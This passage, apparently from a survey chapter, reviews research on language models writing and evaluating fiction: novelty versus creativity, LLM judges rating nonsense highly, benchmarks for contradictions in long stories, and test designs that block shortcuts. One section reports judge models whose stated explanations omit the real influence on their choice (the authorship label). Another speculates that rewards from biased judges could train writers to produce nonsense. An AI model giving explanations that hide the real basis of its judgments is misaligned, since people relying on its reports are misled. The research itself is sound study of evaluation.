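A phrase can be new to a model's training data in an exact sense, and developers have used this kind of newness to measure creativity. An n-gram is a run of *n* words. Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, scored the n-gram novelty of a phrase by searching the training data of two open models. For each word *w*, the search finds *c*, the longest run of words just before it that occurs anywhere in the data, and computes

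$$P(w\mid c)=\frac{\text{count}(c\,w)}{\text{count}(c)}$$

The perplexity of the phrase under these probabilities is its novelty.

The researchers then asked 26 professional writers to read short passages closely. Half of the passages came from fiction in *The New Yorker*. OLMo 7B and the newer OLMo-2 32B wrote the other half from summaries of the human passages. The writers judged whether each marked expression made sense by itself, made sense in context, and was original. An expression counted as creative only if it met all three conditions.

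Novel expressions were more likely to be creative, but about 91% of those in the most novel quarter were not. Most of that 91% must have made sense without striking anyone as original, because the writers marked only 8% of all expressions as failing to fit their context. About a quarter of the creative expressions also had below-average novelty. For example, "Even when you're here, you're not here" uses very common words, but one writer admired how it showed a couple's emotional distance.

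In the human passages, novel expressions fitted their context as well as familiar ones did. In OLMo's passages, the odds that an expression fitted its context fell by about 16% for each standard deviation increase in novelty. In passages from OLMo-2, which is larger and newer, they fell by about 38%.

A small follow-up with five passages each by GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 suggests that stronger models of 2025 still had this problem. The odds that an expression counted as creative were about half as high for these models as for the human authors. GPT-5 had a character say the morning blessings in a whisper "that embarrassed the chairs", a phrase the writers judged not to fit. It could make sense in a story that prepared for it, as could the diner who orders the sound of rain. Ten passages are too few to show whether novelty itself made phrases fit less well in these models' writing.

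### High marks for nonsense

*ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, 2026) reports that Christoph Heilig, of the same Munich university as Schröter, found that OpenAI's models often favor such phrases when judging writing. He began with three plain sentences in which a man walks down a street in the rain and sees a surveillance camera. He then altered them step by step, adding bodily references, film noir atmosphere, technical jargon and other literary-sounding material. The models rated each version's literary quality out of 10, and he repeated the tests many times.

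The most extreme versions were close to gibberish. One began "Goetterdaemmerung's corpus haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash", and the models rated it highly. Heilig reported a similar experiment in August 2025, and in March 2026 he tested models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They consistently rated nonsense above the plain text, even with reasoning features on. The Star doesn't report the scores, so the size of the effect is unclear.

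After the first experiment, Heilig noticed that GPT had begun to label some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and he suspected that someone at OpenAI had adjusted the model to recognise them. A newer model's training text could also have included the phrases. Either way, a fair retest needs new phrases.

Heilig's results show that literary markers can outweigh sense when a model rates a few sentences. His passages have almost no plot for the nonsense to contradict, so the results don't establish whether the same model would choose a nonsensical continuation over one that fits a story.

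Henry Shevlin, of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, agreed that this could bypass a model's judgement. But he doubted that people are very different, since almost any form of intelligence has blind spots. The objection is fair, and having people rate the same texts would test it directly. The professional writers in the study by Saakyan and colleagues did mark strange phrases as out of place, but they were experts who had been told to check for sense. Casual readers asked to rate literary quality might be more generous, or too embarrassed to admit that they understood nothing.

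Models and people do share at least one irrelevant preference. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) found that both favor writing labeled as human. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) measured the effect of such labels on models. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the better of two stories in 100 pairs, all written by people. GPT-4o chose the first story 78% of the time when it was labeled as human-written and the second as written by a language model, and 62% when the researchers swapped the labels. For Gemini, the figures were 83% and 61%.

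The models never mentioned the labels in their explanations. They praised qualities of the writing instead. A judge's stated reasons may therefore not reveal that a word like "haemorrhaged" affected its choice.

### Can judges teach the style?

Heilig's findings suggest one way training could produce this kind of prose. If developers reward a model according to an LLM judge's scores, and the judge gives higher scores to text with bodily metaphors or jargon, the model will learn to use them whether or not they fit. By the formula for preference training, even a small increase in score can be enough. Judges' rewards can change how models write, as they did for the models that learned to continue the story of Kimmy's plane crash. Heilig warns that the effect could pass from one generation of models to the next, because developers increasingly use models to evaluate other models.

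The judges would have to be poor at detecting when a phrase does not fit, and there is some evidence that they are. Saakyan and colleagues tested whether leading models could find the expressions professional writers had marked. The models did much better than chance, but they did worst on expressions that did not fit their context. A judge that detects originality more reliably than bad fit will tend to reward original phrases that do not fit, such as the embarrassed chairs.

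In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) tested a related worry, that the same training might make a model both write predictably and favour predictable writing. They followed two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through each stage of post-training. At every stage, the models wrote very short stories for ten prompts and judged 200 pairs of stories written by the other family.

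The models' stories became more predictable after post-training. When scored by the other family's base model, the post-trained stories had 7% to 9% lower surprisal per token for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% lower for Zephyr. This fits the idea that prose that sounds novel to a reader can be predictable to a model, though the study did not measure how novel the stories sounded to people.

The trained models barely changed as judges. When they were asked which of two stories was better, each one's estimated preference for the more predictable story grew by less than one percentage point. The test used only ten prompts, so an increase of about 5 points is still possible for the pairs that differed most in predictability. The result suggests that a model's writing can narrow without a matching change in which stories it prefers. This counts against the simplest version of the loop, in which writer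 and judge drift together.

Nik Khah and Bahreini's result does not rule out Heilig's version, because they did not train any model on these judges' scores. They also measured predictability rather than literary markers, and a page of stock metaphors can be highly predictable.

Their control test came closer to Heilig's experiment. They paired intact stories with copies that had the words shuffled, and asked each judge either which was "more creative" or which was "better". The table shows how often the judge preferred the intact story.

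| Judge | "More creative" | "Better" |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 95% | 100% |
| OLMo-2, after imitating examples | 47% | 97% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 47% | 98% |
| OLMo-2, final | 48% | 98% |
| Zephyr, base | 88% | 97% |
| Zephyr, after imitating examples | 13% | 88% |
| Zephyr, after preference training | 40% | 98% |

After learning to imitate examples, Zephyr called the scrambled words more creative 87% of the time. Nik Khah and Bahreini think it treated "creative" as meaning "unusual", whether or not the text made sense. Most of the other trained judges tended to choose whichever story came first. When the question used the word "better" instead, nearly all of them preferred the coherent story, so the wording of the question can decide whether a judge rewards nonsense. Heilig asked about literary quality, which might work like either "creative" or "better", and his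 models were far larger.

In a follow-up, Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to make Zephyr write stories that were less predictable but just as good. They first told it to write a response that it would assign a probability below 10%. The results were no less predictable than usual, and the researchers suggest that the model had defaulted to melodrama, with another set of stock plots involving apocalypses, last calls and hidden rooms.

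Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 made the stories less predictable but also less coherent. The two researchers, without knowing which stories were which, rated four of the less predictable stories 2, 3, 4 and 4 out of 5 for coherence, and gave the four ordinary stories 5 each. In one of the less predictable stories, a map shows a river that has not existed for centuries, but a paragraph later someone must have erased the river from the map. Four pairs is a very small sample, but it illustrates why high surprisal cannot be used to measure originality.

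### What models choose when they do not have to write

A model's prose may be ornate because it favours style over plot, or because style is easier for it to produce. In *Style over Story*, Jung, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate preference from ability by having models choose constraints for a story without writing it. The researchers wrote 200 constraints of similar length, 50 each on events, style, characters and setting. Six models, including GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and versions of Claude and Gemini, each chose 20 from the full list, which was in random order with no category labels.

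Across 2,880 runs, the models chose style constraints 1.67 times as often as event constraints. They chose character and setting constraints only slightly more often than event constraints, at 1.10 and 1.05 times the rate. A typical set of 20 would have about seven constraints on style and four on events. Within style, the models tended to choose tone and mood, and rarely chose instructions to imitate a particular author. When prompted for unconventional, experimental choices, they picked event constraints 19% less often and character constraints 29% less often than under a basic prompt.

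Jung and colleagues conclude that the models have a latent preference for expressive form over narrative content. The task may have encouraged this, because the models also had to explain how their choices fitted together. A melancholy tone fits almost any plot, but two plot events can easily exclude each other, so stylistic constraints are safer when choosing twenty. Choosing a constraint also differs from following it, so a model that selects a melancholy tone may still write a continuation in which Mary avoids the cheeseburger.

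## Contradictions in long stories

Researchers planted a single contradiction in the short paired stories about Mary and Kim and measured how a model responded. A model writing a long story makes up most of the facts itself and can contradict any of them thousands of words later. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, ConStory-Bench, for counting how often this happens.

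It consists of 2,000 prompts, each asking for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. In 751 of them the model gets little more than a premise, in 422 it expands an outline, and in 395 it fills in the events between a given beginning and ending. The other 432 are continuations. The published example of a continuation prompt describes an opening scene, a prank in an online shooting game, but does not include the scene's text, so even in this task the model itself writes nearly every fact that it could later contradict.

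A checker built on OpenAI's o4-mini then searches each story for five kinds of error: in the timeline and plot, the characters, the rules and geography of the world, factual details such as names and ages, and the narration and style. It picks out suspicious passages, compares them in pairs, and has to quote both passages in any contradiction. In one story, Dorian has blue eyes, and eleven paragraphs later he and his twin have "matching emerald eyes".

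The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, averaged over stories. If story *i* has *eᵢ* errors and *wᵢ* words,

$$\text{error density}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e_i}{w_i/10{,}000}$$

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Continuation prompts only | Errors per story | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 0.113 | 0.093 | 0.09 | 9,050 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.305 | 0.233 | 0.16 | 5,584 |
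| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 0.387 | 0.37 | 8,929 |
| MiniMax-M1-80k | 3.447 | 3.411 | 0.38 | 1,442 |
| LongAlign-13B | 3.664 | 2.277 | 0.20 | 1,624 |

GPT-5's score equals about one reported error per eleven stories. Most errors across models involved factual details and timelines. Most models made fewer errors on continuation prompts than on bare premises, where Claude's error density was 0.670.

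The worst scores exaggerate the gap because they come from systems whose stories were much shorter than requested. About nine in ten of LongAlign's stories had fewer than 1,000 words. One error in a 500-word story counts as 20 per 10,000 words, and the average gives that story as much weight as a 9,000-word one. Dividing total errors by total words gives about 1.2 errors per 10,000 words for LongAlign and 0.4 for Claude, a threefold gap instead of a sevenfold one.

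### How much depends on the judge

To test the checker, Li, Guo and colleagues used a model to plant 1,000 contradictions in 200 stories. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of its reports were correct. If it does equally well on accidental errors, the true rates are about 1.6 times the reported ones. Two professional web novelists found fewer than a fifth of the planted errors, but they checked all 200 stories in two days, for a dollar a story, so a careful reader would probably find more.

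Some of the checker's reports look like false alarms, including some that the paper presents as successes. In one, the narrator has been hitchhiking since "a full decade before the millennium turned" and later says it has been "about six years". Somebody who set off in 1990 could truthfully say that in 1996. Another narrator lives under the ruins of an opera house and mentions a night when it was full of life, which sounds like a memory.

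The checker also records only whether each of 19 error subtypes occurs in a story, not how often, according to *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026). If three characters change eye colour, it counts one error.

Scores for 2026 models show how much the choice of judge matters. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) kept o4-mini as the judge and required stories of at least 12,000 words. GPT-5.4-nano scored 0.079, GPT-5 0.204, Qwen3.5-Plus 0.330 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.660. Each model wrote only 20 stories, so these scores correspond to totals of about 2, 5, 8 and 16 errors, and the order of the first three could easily be due to chance.

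Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, used the same way of counting with a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On stories of about 9,400 words, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 6.2 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 5.4. Wan and Chen used only bare premises, on which DeepSeek-V4-Flash had scored 1.3 with the o4-mini judge, so its score was about five times as high on comparable prompts. That difference is larger than the gap between GPT-5 and Claude in the original results.

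The stricter judge has the opposite weakness to o4-mini. It caught 119 of the 120 blatant contradictions that Wan and Chen inserted, but it also reported a contradiction of the kind being tested in 6 of 24 harmless pairs of statements. Error densities can therefore be compared only when the same judge, with the same instructions, has read all the stories.

### One planted error in a human story

Ahuja and colleagues made the counting problem easier by starting from human stories with known errors. They define a continuity error as a statement that the rest of the story, together with what readers ordinarily believe, implies to be false. Their test, Flawed Fictions, uses the following procedure:

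1. A language model divides a story into three acts and lists the facts that the first act establishes. It keeps those of moderate importance to the later plot.
2. The model rewrites the whole story so that one of these facts is false.
3. The researchers join the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.
4. A model checks the altered lines five times, and the story survives if at least four checks find a contradiction. At least three people then judge it, and the majority decides.

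People accepted about 70% of the stories they saw, which left 207 altered stories. Adding 207 unaltered stories brings the test to 414, averaging 731 words each.

A harder version of the task also requires identifying the sentence with the error and the sentence it contradicts. Always answering "no error" scores 0.50, because half of the stories have none. The English students scored 0.68, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.67, OpenAI's o1 0.65 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.38. A program that checked pairs of sentences for contradictions scored 0.04. Two sentences can seem contradictory in isolation but be consistent within the story, as was probably the case with the opera house.

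Performance fell sharply on longer stories. On a set of 200 stories averaging 2,703 words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score for spotting errors fell from 76% to 56%, and its score for locating them fell from 0.67 to 0.35. The best locating score on this set was 0.53, barely above the 0.51 earned by always answering "no error". But the longer stories are all fairy tales, while the shorter set is more varied, so length may not explain the whole drop. There are also no human scores for the longer stories.

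More reasoning seldom helped. At its highest reasoning setting, o3-mini wrote over 5,000 tokens of reasoning per story but located errors slightly less well than at its lowest. Models tended to mistake a character's bluff for a contradiction, miscount the characters still alive, or flag magic in a fairy tale as an error. People rarely flagged errors that weren't there, but they missed more of the real ones. There seem to be no published scores for 2026 models on this test.

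### Length and position

A story with *n* statements contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs that could conflict, so doubling its length roughly quadruples the number of possible contradictions. Li, Guo and colleagues found that errors grew only about in proportion to length. The correlation between length and errors was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If this is right, the risk of an error on each new page stays about the same as the story grows.

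A judge that overlooks more errors in longer texts could produce the same pattern. When Wan and Chen had a judge read complete stories, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions at 20,000 words and only 9.3 at 100,000. They therefore told the judge to check roughly the last 10,000 words against everything before them, and to report only contradictions that surfaced in those last words.

The researchers compared two ways of having a model write a novel chapter by chapter. In the first, the model rewrites a summary of the story after each chapter and uses it to write the next. In the second, the model keeps a structured record with an entry for each character, past event and unresolved plot thread, and it can look up earlier chapters. The table gives the number of contradictions per 10,000 words, counting every instance, even when several are of the same kind.

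| Model and memory | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, record | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, record | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

Most of the increase in the rate comes between 10,000 and 20,000 words. The method makes some increase likely there, because in the shortest stories the judge checks every chapter, including the first, which has nothing before it to contradict. Beyond 20,000 words the rate hardly changes, even for models working from a summary. This supports roughly linear growth in the number of contradictions, at least for novels written in this way.

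Li, Guo and colleagues also report that contradictions cluster around the middle of a story. For six of the seven error types they examined, the original fact appears on average a fifth to a quarter of the way in, and the contradiction between 34% and 49%. Shifts in narrative perspective, the seventh type, come much earlier. But an average near the middle does not show that errors cluster there. If two conflicting sentences fell at random points, the later one would on average be 67% of the way through, so the contradictions come earlier than random placement would predict. This may be because openings are full of names, ages and places that the next chapters mention again. The checker may also be less thorough towards the end.

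### A lost fact or a stronger default

For those six types, the average gap between a fact and its contradiction was 23% to 31% of the story, or about 2,000 to 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. A model writing the whole story in one go still has the fact in its input, so the contradiction must have a cause other than missing text.

Li, Guo and colleagues looked for a clue in the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens:

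$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Average entropy was higher in passages with errors than in the text as a whole, by 19% in a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and by 12% in one with 30 billion. The researchers conclude that models err when they are uncertain, and that software could treat high entropy as a warning. In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues use uncertainty this way, to decide where to check more carefully but not whether a sentence is wrong.

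The comparison is flawed because contradictions often involve names, ages and colours, which are harder to predict than most prose even when they are correct. A fairer baseline would be sentences that restate similar details correctly.

If the difference survives that check, it suggests that many contradictions arise when a model fills in a detail it has lost. Suppose the earlier mention of Dorian's blue eyes no longer influences the model, and it gives green a probability of 0.35, brown 0.30, blue 0.20 and grey 0.15. The entropy is 1.9 bits, and the model will probably contradict the story. By contrast, GPT-3 gave "she" a probability of 100% for Sally, the man in the spilled-milk story, so the entropy was zero. A strong default apparently overrode what the story said about him.

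Entropy alone cannot distinguish the two cases. A model that had lost the fact about Sally would also write "she" with near certainty, because most Sallys are women. A model clearly influenced by the story might give "blue" a probability of 0.60 and still write "green", because the software samples from the model's probabilities.

A better measurement would keep the text fixed up to the wrong word and remove only the fact, wherever the story mentions it. The pull of the fact is then the change in the log-odds of the right word over the wrong one:

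$$\text{pull}=\ln\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{story})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{story})}-\ln\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{story without the fact})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{story without the fact})}$$

In the invented example of Mary's dinner, the fact that she is vegetarian shifts the odds towards the soup by a factor of 15. This estimate uses the probabilities without the story in place of those without the fact. In log-odds, the shift is ln 15, or 2.7, but the cheeseburger is the default and starts 3.0 ahead, so it remains more likely even though the model is using the fact.

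A pull near zero needs a second test, because the model might still be able to retrieve the fact. The researcher can stop the story at the same point and ask the model what colour Dorian's eyes are.

| What went wrong | Pull of the fact | Answer to a direct question |
|---|---|---|
| The model has lost the fact | about zero | a guess |
| The model can retrieve the fact but does not use it here | about zero | correct |
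| A default outweighs the fact | positive but too small | correct |

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) cites a similar experiment that rescored a fixed text under different prompts and found that the prompt's influence faded as the text grew. The paper also warns against using attention weights to estimate this influence, because some tokens receive a lot of attention without passing on any information about the prompt. None of the long-story studies discussed here measured how strongly a fact influenced the model at the point of contradiction.

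### What summaries leave out

When a model continues a story from a summary, details lost from the summary can lead to contradictions in the story. In one of Wan and Chen's stories, a prophecy-stone sings in two early chapters. The summary gradually turned the singing into pulsing and humming, and recorded that the stone "has never sung for him". The next chapter then described the stone as singing for the first time since an earlier event, the Ember-Scar. At 2,644 words, the summary had room for the singing, but repeated paraphrasing had removed it.

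Exact details are especially likely to be contradicted. In a 100,000-word story by GPT-5.6 Luna, Dr. Vale says she was born in 1961, the summary gives the year as "approximately 1963", and a late chapter gives the date as 6 February 1963. The model had no access to the earlier chapter when it wrote the late one, so a default could not have overridden the correct date.

A structured record avoids some of this drift, but it can also preserve mistakes. In one story that used such a record, Bishop Armitage became Bishop Haldane by the fifth chapter and kept the wrong name afterward.

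Models can introduce contradictions when they summarize a story, even when they have the complete text. Ahuja and colleagues had models summarize 200 fairy tales in about 1,000 words each, then used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with a second check, to look for continuity errors. It flagged errors in 31% of the original tales and in 45% of the summaries by GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate of the models tested. In one tale, a dragon's brothers wake him from a year-long sleep, and he chases the prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon chases the prince when the dragon should still be asleep.

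Modern retellings of 207 stories showed a larger increase, from 14% in the originals to 27% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 53% for GPT-4o-mini. A talking horse is normal in a fairy tale, but in a modern city other characters should react to it. The detector also reported errors in many human stories, and models like it sometimes mistake magic for a plot hole, so the percentages are too uncertain to take at face value. Some of the rise in the retellings may come from magic that only looks out of place. That explanation works less well for the summaries, which keep the original setting.

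### Knowledge a character cannot have

In the test by Yang and colleagues, Mark doesn't know that his dog has found an injured person, yet some models have him call an ambulance. Forgetting can hardly explain these errors, because the stories with a choice of next action average only 93 words and the relevant facts are still in the model's input. The models seem instead to default to what people generally do when somebody is hurt, regardless of what Mark knows.

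GPT-5 drafted the test items from summaries of 500 human stories. In each summary, it found or added a fact that a character could not know. For the version in which models look for errors, it then rewrote an event so that the character acted on that fact. These stories average 601 words. People corrected about 40% of the items and removed any explicit statement that the character did not know the fact.

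The hints that helped GPT-5.4 find the error also helped people and other models, but not in the same way. A score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Who looked for the error | No help | Fact and action highlighted | Also told to consider what the character knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.61 | 0.86 | not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.61 |

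Highlighting the relevant sentences produced most of people's improvement, so they had mainly overlooked those sentences. Gemini also gained most from highlighting. GPT-5.4 gained more from the reminder about knowledge, but that reminder reveals the kind of error to look for.

Longer reasoning made little difference. GPT-5 judged 57% to 59% of the stories correctly at all three reasoning settings. The scores for Mark and the other characters barely changed when models wrote the next action in their own words and GPT-5 matched their answers to the two options, so the multiple-choice format does not explain those results.

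## Tests that separate following the story from using a shortcut

A model that has Mark call an ambulance is probably following a default, but a default can also produce a right answer. A test designer can rule out shortcuts one at a time, but each change to the design leaves other shortcuts open. In a simple test item, the model reads that Mary is a vegetarian and then chooses whether she orders the lentil soup or a cheeseburger.

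### Removing the story

The designer starts with an ending-only baseline, which tests whether a model can pick the right ending without seeing the story. *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever* (2019) describes this check on COPA, the test of everyday cause and effect on which a simple style classifier had scored close to chance. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, scored 59.6% after training on the answers alone. One cue was the word "a", which appeared in only one of the two answers in 21% of the training items. The answer containing it was right 57.5% of the time.

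HellaSwag showed that discarding the items a model solves without the story removes only the cues that model can detect. This filtering also doesn't show what a model does when it has the story.

### Crossing two stories with two endings

The next step is to write a second story in which the other ending is right. In one story Mary is a vegetarian, and in the other she eats meat at every meal and can't stand soup. Both stories have the same two possible endings, and a model gets credit only if it chooses the right ending for each story.

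Whatever attracts a model to an ending by itself, such as its length, its grammar or how often people order the dish, is the same after both stories. A rule that looks only at the endings therefore picks the same one twice. It gets 50% of the items right and none of the pairs. Tossing a coin also gets 50% of the items, but 25% of the pairs. In general, if a model gets a share *a* of the items right, its share *p* of the pairs must satisfy

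$$\max(0,\,2a-1)\;\le\;p\;\le\;a$$

A model that gets 75% of items right could get both items right in anywhere from 50% to 75% of pairs. At the lower end, it follows the story in half of the pairs and picks the same ending twice in the other half. If its errors were scattered at random, it would get about 56% of pairs right. The pair score therefore helps to show what kind of errors a model makes, which can't be determined from the item score alone.

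Balanced COPA, introduced in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans can be Clever*, applies this idea to training. For each of COPA's 500 training items, people wrote a new premise that made the wrong answer right. For example, changing the premise from a stain coming out of a shirt to the shirt no longer having a hole changes the right answer from "I bleached the shirt" to "I patched the shirt." The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on either the original or the balanced items and tested both on COPA's original test set. They called a test item easy if the answers-only model solved it in all three of its training runs. The table gives accuracy in percent.

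| Model | Training items | Easy items | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 500 original | 83.9 | 71.9 |
| BERT | 500 balanced | 76.8 | 72.8 |
| BERT | 1,000 balanced | 74.7 | 74.4 |
| RoBERTa | 500 original | 91.6 | 85.3 |
| RoBERTa | 500 balanced | 87.4 | 85.4 |
| RoBERTa | 1,000 balanced | 88.9 | 89.0 |

The researchers conclude that BERT exploits the cues when they are available but can learn the task to some degree without them. The rows with 500 balanced items are the fairest comparison, because the full balanced set is twice as large as the original. In those rows, both models lose accuracy on the easy items and hardly change on the hard ones. Balancing the data seems to have removed cues the models relied on, and the improvement on hard items came mostly from having more examples. RoBERTa lost some accuracy on the easy items, so it had probably used the cues a little too, although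 the researchers conclude that it does not appear to. Because the test set had no mirrored items, nobody could score these models by pair.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) applies pair scoring to whole novels with a benchmark called NoCha. Readers of 67 novels, nearly all published in 2023 or 2024, wrote 1,001 pairs of claims, each with a true claim and a false one about the same event. A model receives the book with one claim at a time and must judge both claims correctly to get credit for the pair. GPT-4o did best, with 55.8% of pairs. All five open models scored below the 25% expected from random guessing, and one got only 3.9%. A model that called nearly every claim true would get a similarly low score on pairs, even though it would judge about half of the individual claims correctly.

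Human readers agreed with the intended label on 148 of 152 claims (97.4%), scored individually rather than in pairs. Even if the four disagreements were all in different pairs, readers would have labeled both claims correctly in about 95% of pairs.

NoCha changes the claim but not the book, so each claim is always true or always false. A model that could recognise false claims by their style would pass without reading the book. Scoring claims in pairs prevents a model from benefiting by favouring one answer, but clues in the claims themselves can still help it unless the test adds a second story in which the false claim is true.

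### Matching the words

Crossing the stories still leaves word association, which was the difficulty with the peanut in love. A story about a vegetarian may mention tofu and vegetables, for example. The remedy is to use the same words in both stories:

- Mary is a vegetarian. Tom eats meat at every meal.
- Tom is a vegetarian. Mary eats meat at every meal.

An average of word vectors is identical for the two versions, so it can't predict what Mary orders. A simple rule that matches "vegetarian" to the nearest name still can, because the word comes right after the name of the person it describes. The designer can block that rule by sometimes writing "Tom, who often cooks for Mary, is a vegetarian", where Mary's name is nearer than Tom's.

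Some test designs remove one shortcut but introduce another. *GSLM2* (2026), a paper on models that generate speech, uses a version of the Story Cloze Test in which the wrong ending is the right ending of a different story. Since every ending is the right one for some story, the writing habits that gave away the right ending in the original test no longer help. But the wrong ending is usually about a different topic, so a model can succeed by matching topics.

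Beyer, Loáiciga and Schlangen (2021), in *Is Incoherence Surprising?*, kept the words of each story the same and changed only the order of the sentences. In 1,871 five-sentence stories, they shuffled the first four sentences and left the last in place. A model that follows the sequence of events should assign higher surprisal to the last sentence after the shuffled version. The smallest GPT-2 did so in 50% of the stories, which is chance level. DialoGPT, a version of GPT-2 trained further on Reddit conversations, did so in 44%. When the researchers shuffled all five sentences and compared the surprisal of the whole text, the figures rose to 86% and 78%.

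The low scores are partly due to the stories. In one, friends invite the narrator to a club, the narrator dances terribly and breaks a friend's toe, and the last sentence is a request to stay home the next weekend. The request makes sense as long as the broken toe comes somewhere before it. Shuffling a story keeps its words the same but doesn't guarantee that the ending becomes wrong, a problem Beyer and colleagues noticed.

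They also tested whether DialoGPT assigns a lower probability to a statement that contradicts what the same speaker said earlier. "I am a kindergarten teacher" contradicts "I am a nurse" only if the same person says both. The two versions of each test case differed only in a marker for a change of speaker. DialoGPT gave the second statement a lower probability when the speaker stayed the same in 59% of 4,041 cases. Some of the supposed contradictions were doubtful, since a kindergarten teacher can use nursing skills as a volunteer. A change of speaker may also make any change of subject more probable, so even a higher score would have needed another control.

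### Scoring by contextual gain

Scoring endings by contextual gain instead of raw probability removes the advantage of common endings such as the cheeseburger. The next table repeats the invented numbers for vegetarian Mary and adds numbers for the Mary who eats meat.

| | No story | Vegetarian Mary | Gain | Meat-eating Mary | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cheeseburger | 0.020 | 0.004 | −1.61 | 0.030 | +0.41 |
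| lentil soup | 0.001 | 0.003 | +1.10 | 0.0005 | −0.69 |

The model fails the pair when scored by raw probability, because it picks the cheeseburger after both stories. When scored by contextual gain, it picks the soup for the vegetarian and the cheeseburger for the meat-eater, so it passes. The two scores show that the model used the story but gave it too little weight.

A crossed test can get a similar result without estimating a prior. The designer compares each ending across the two stories, checking that the soup is more likely after the vegetarian's story and the cheeseburger more likely after the meat-eater's. Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used this rule in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)* for 4,374 short items about physical and social life. In one item, a piano is in front of Ali, and it ends up on his right if he turns left and on his left if he turns right.

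Comparing the same text in two contexts also keeps differences in wording from affecting the result. Holtzman and colleagues give the example of a bar that closed either because it was crowded or because it was 3 AM. GPT-3 assigned a higher probability to the crowd, although closing time is the better explanation. It also gave "it was 3:30AM" a log-probability of about −20, compared with −16 for "it was 3 AM", though the two mean nearly the same. When the researchers instead measured the probability of "the bar closed" after each reason, both times gave a log-probability of about −12, which was higher than the crowd's.

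They reversed the rest of COPA in the same way. On the reversed items, the largest GPT-3 scored 83.6% with every scoring method, because the methods differ only when the scored texts differ. On the original items, it scored 85.2% by raw probability and 89.2% by contextual gain. Reversing a five-sentence story is much harder, because the ending would have to come first and still read naturally.

Contextual gain is itself biased towards rare endings. Because no probability can exceed one, an ending's gain cannot exceed −log P(ending). With the numbers above, the cheeseburger can gain at most 3.9 and the soup 6.9, while an ending with a prior of one in a billion can gain up to 20.7. Suppose that in one such ending Mary asks the waiter to apologise to the cows, and that her being a vegetarian makes this 30 times more likely. Its gain is 3.4, three times the soup's, although the model would write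 it about once in 33 million attempts.

An ending can also have a higher gain because it repeats words from the story. "Mary ordered the vegetarian veal" is very unlikely without the story and somewhat less unlikely once the word "vegetarian" has appeared, even though it makes no sense. A designer who scores by gain should choose endings that are about equally likely without the story and share a similar number of words with it.

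### Crossing the expected with the coherent

Each pair so far contrasts an ending that fits the story with one that doesn't. A further test varies separately how common an ending is and whether it fits.

| | Fits vegetarian Mary | Contradicts the story |
|---|---|---|
| Common order | fries and a coffee | a cheeseburger |
| Rare order | a slice of every pie on the menu | pickled pigs' feet |

The decisive comparison is between the pies, which are the right answer, and the cheeseburger. A model that favors typical endings will choose the cheeseburger, but one that favors odd endings will choose the pies for the wrong reason. Comparing the fries with the pigs' feet exposes this second model, because it will choose the pigs' feet. Only a model that passes both comparisons has been shown to choose endings by coherence.

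The test designer has to measure how common an order is without using the story, for example by asking people what customers usually order in diners. After reading about Mary, a good reader no longer expects a cheeseburger, so a measure taken then would also reflect how well the order fits the story.

Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, made a similar comparison with single sentences. They wrote 360 sentences with clauses nested inside one another, half plausible and half implausible. In "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail", the waiter is grammatically the one who delivered the mail, though common knowledge suggests it was the mailman. DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on both kinds when the sentences had one or two nested clauses. With more nesting, they did better on the plausible ones,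 and at six levels the average gap exceeded nine percentage points.

The models seem to have relied more on plausibility as the grammar became harder to follow. But the implausible sentences, unlike the plausible ones, use rare verbs specific to one animal or job, such as "echolocated", which could also make a long sentence harder. On questions about the consequences of an action, models did worse with the plausible sentences.

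### Surprise and coherence in detective stories

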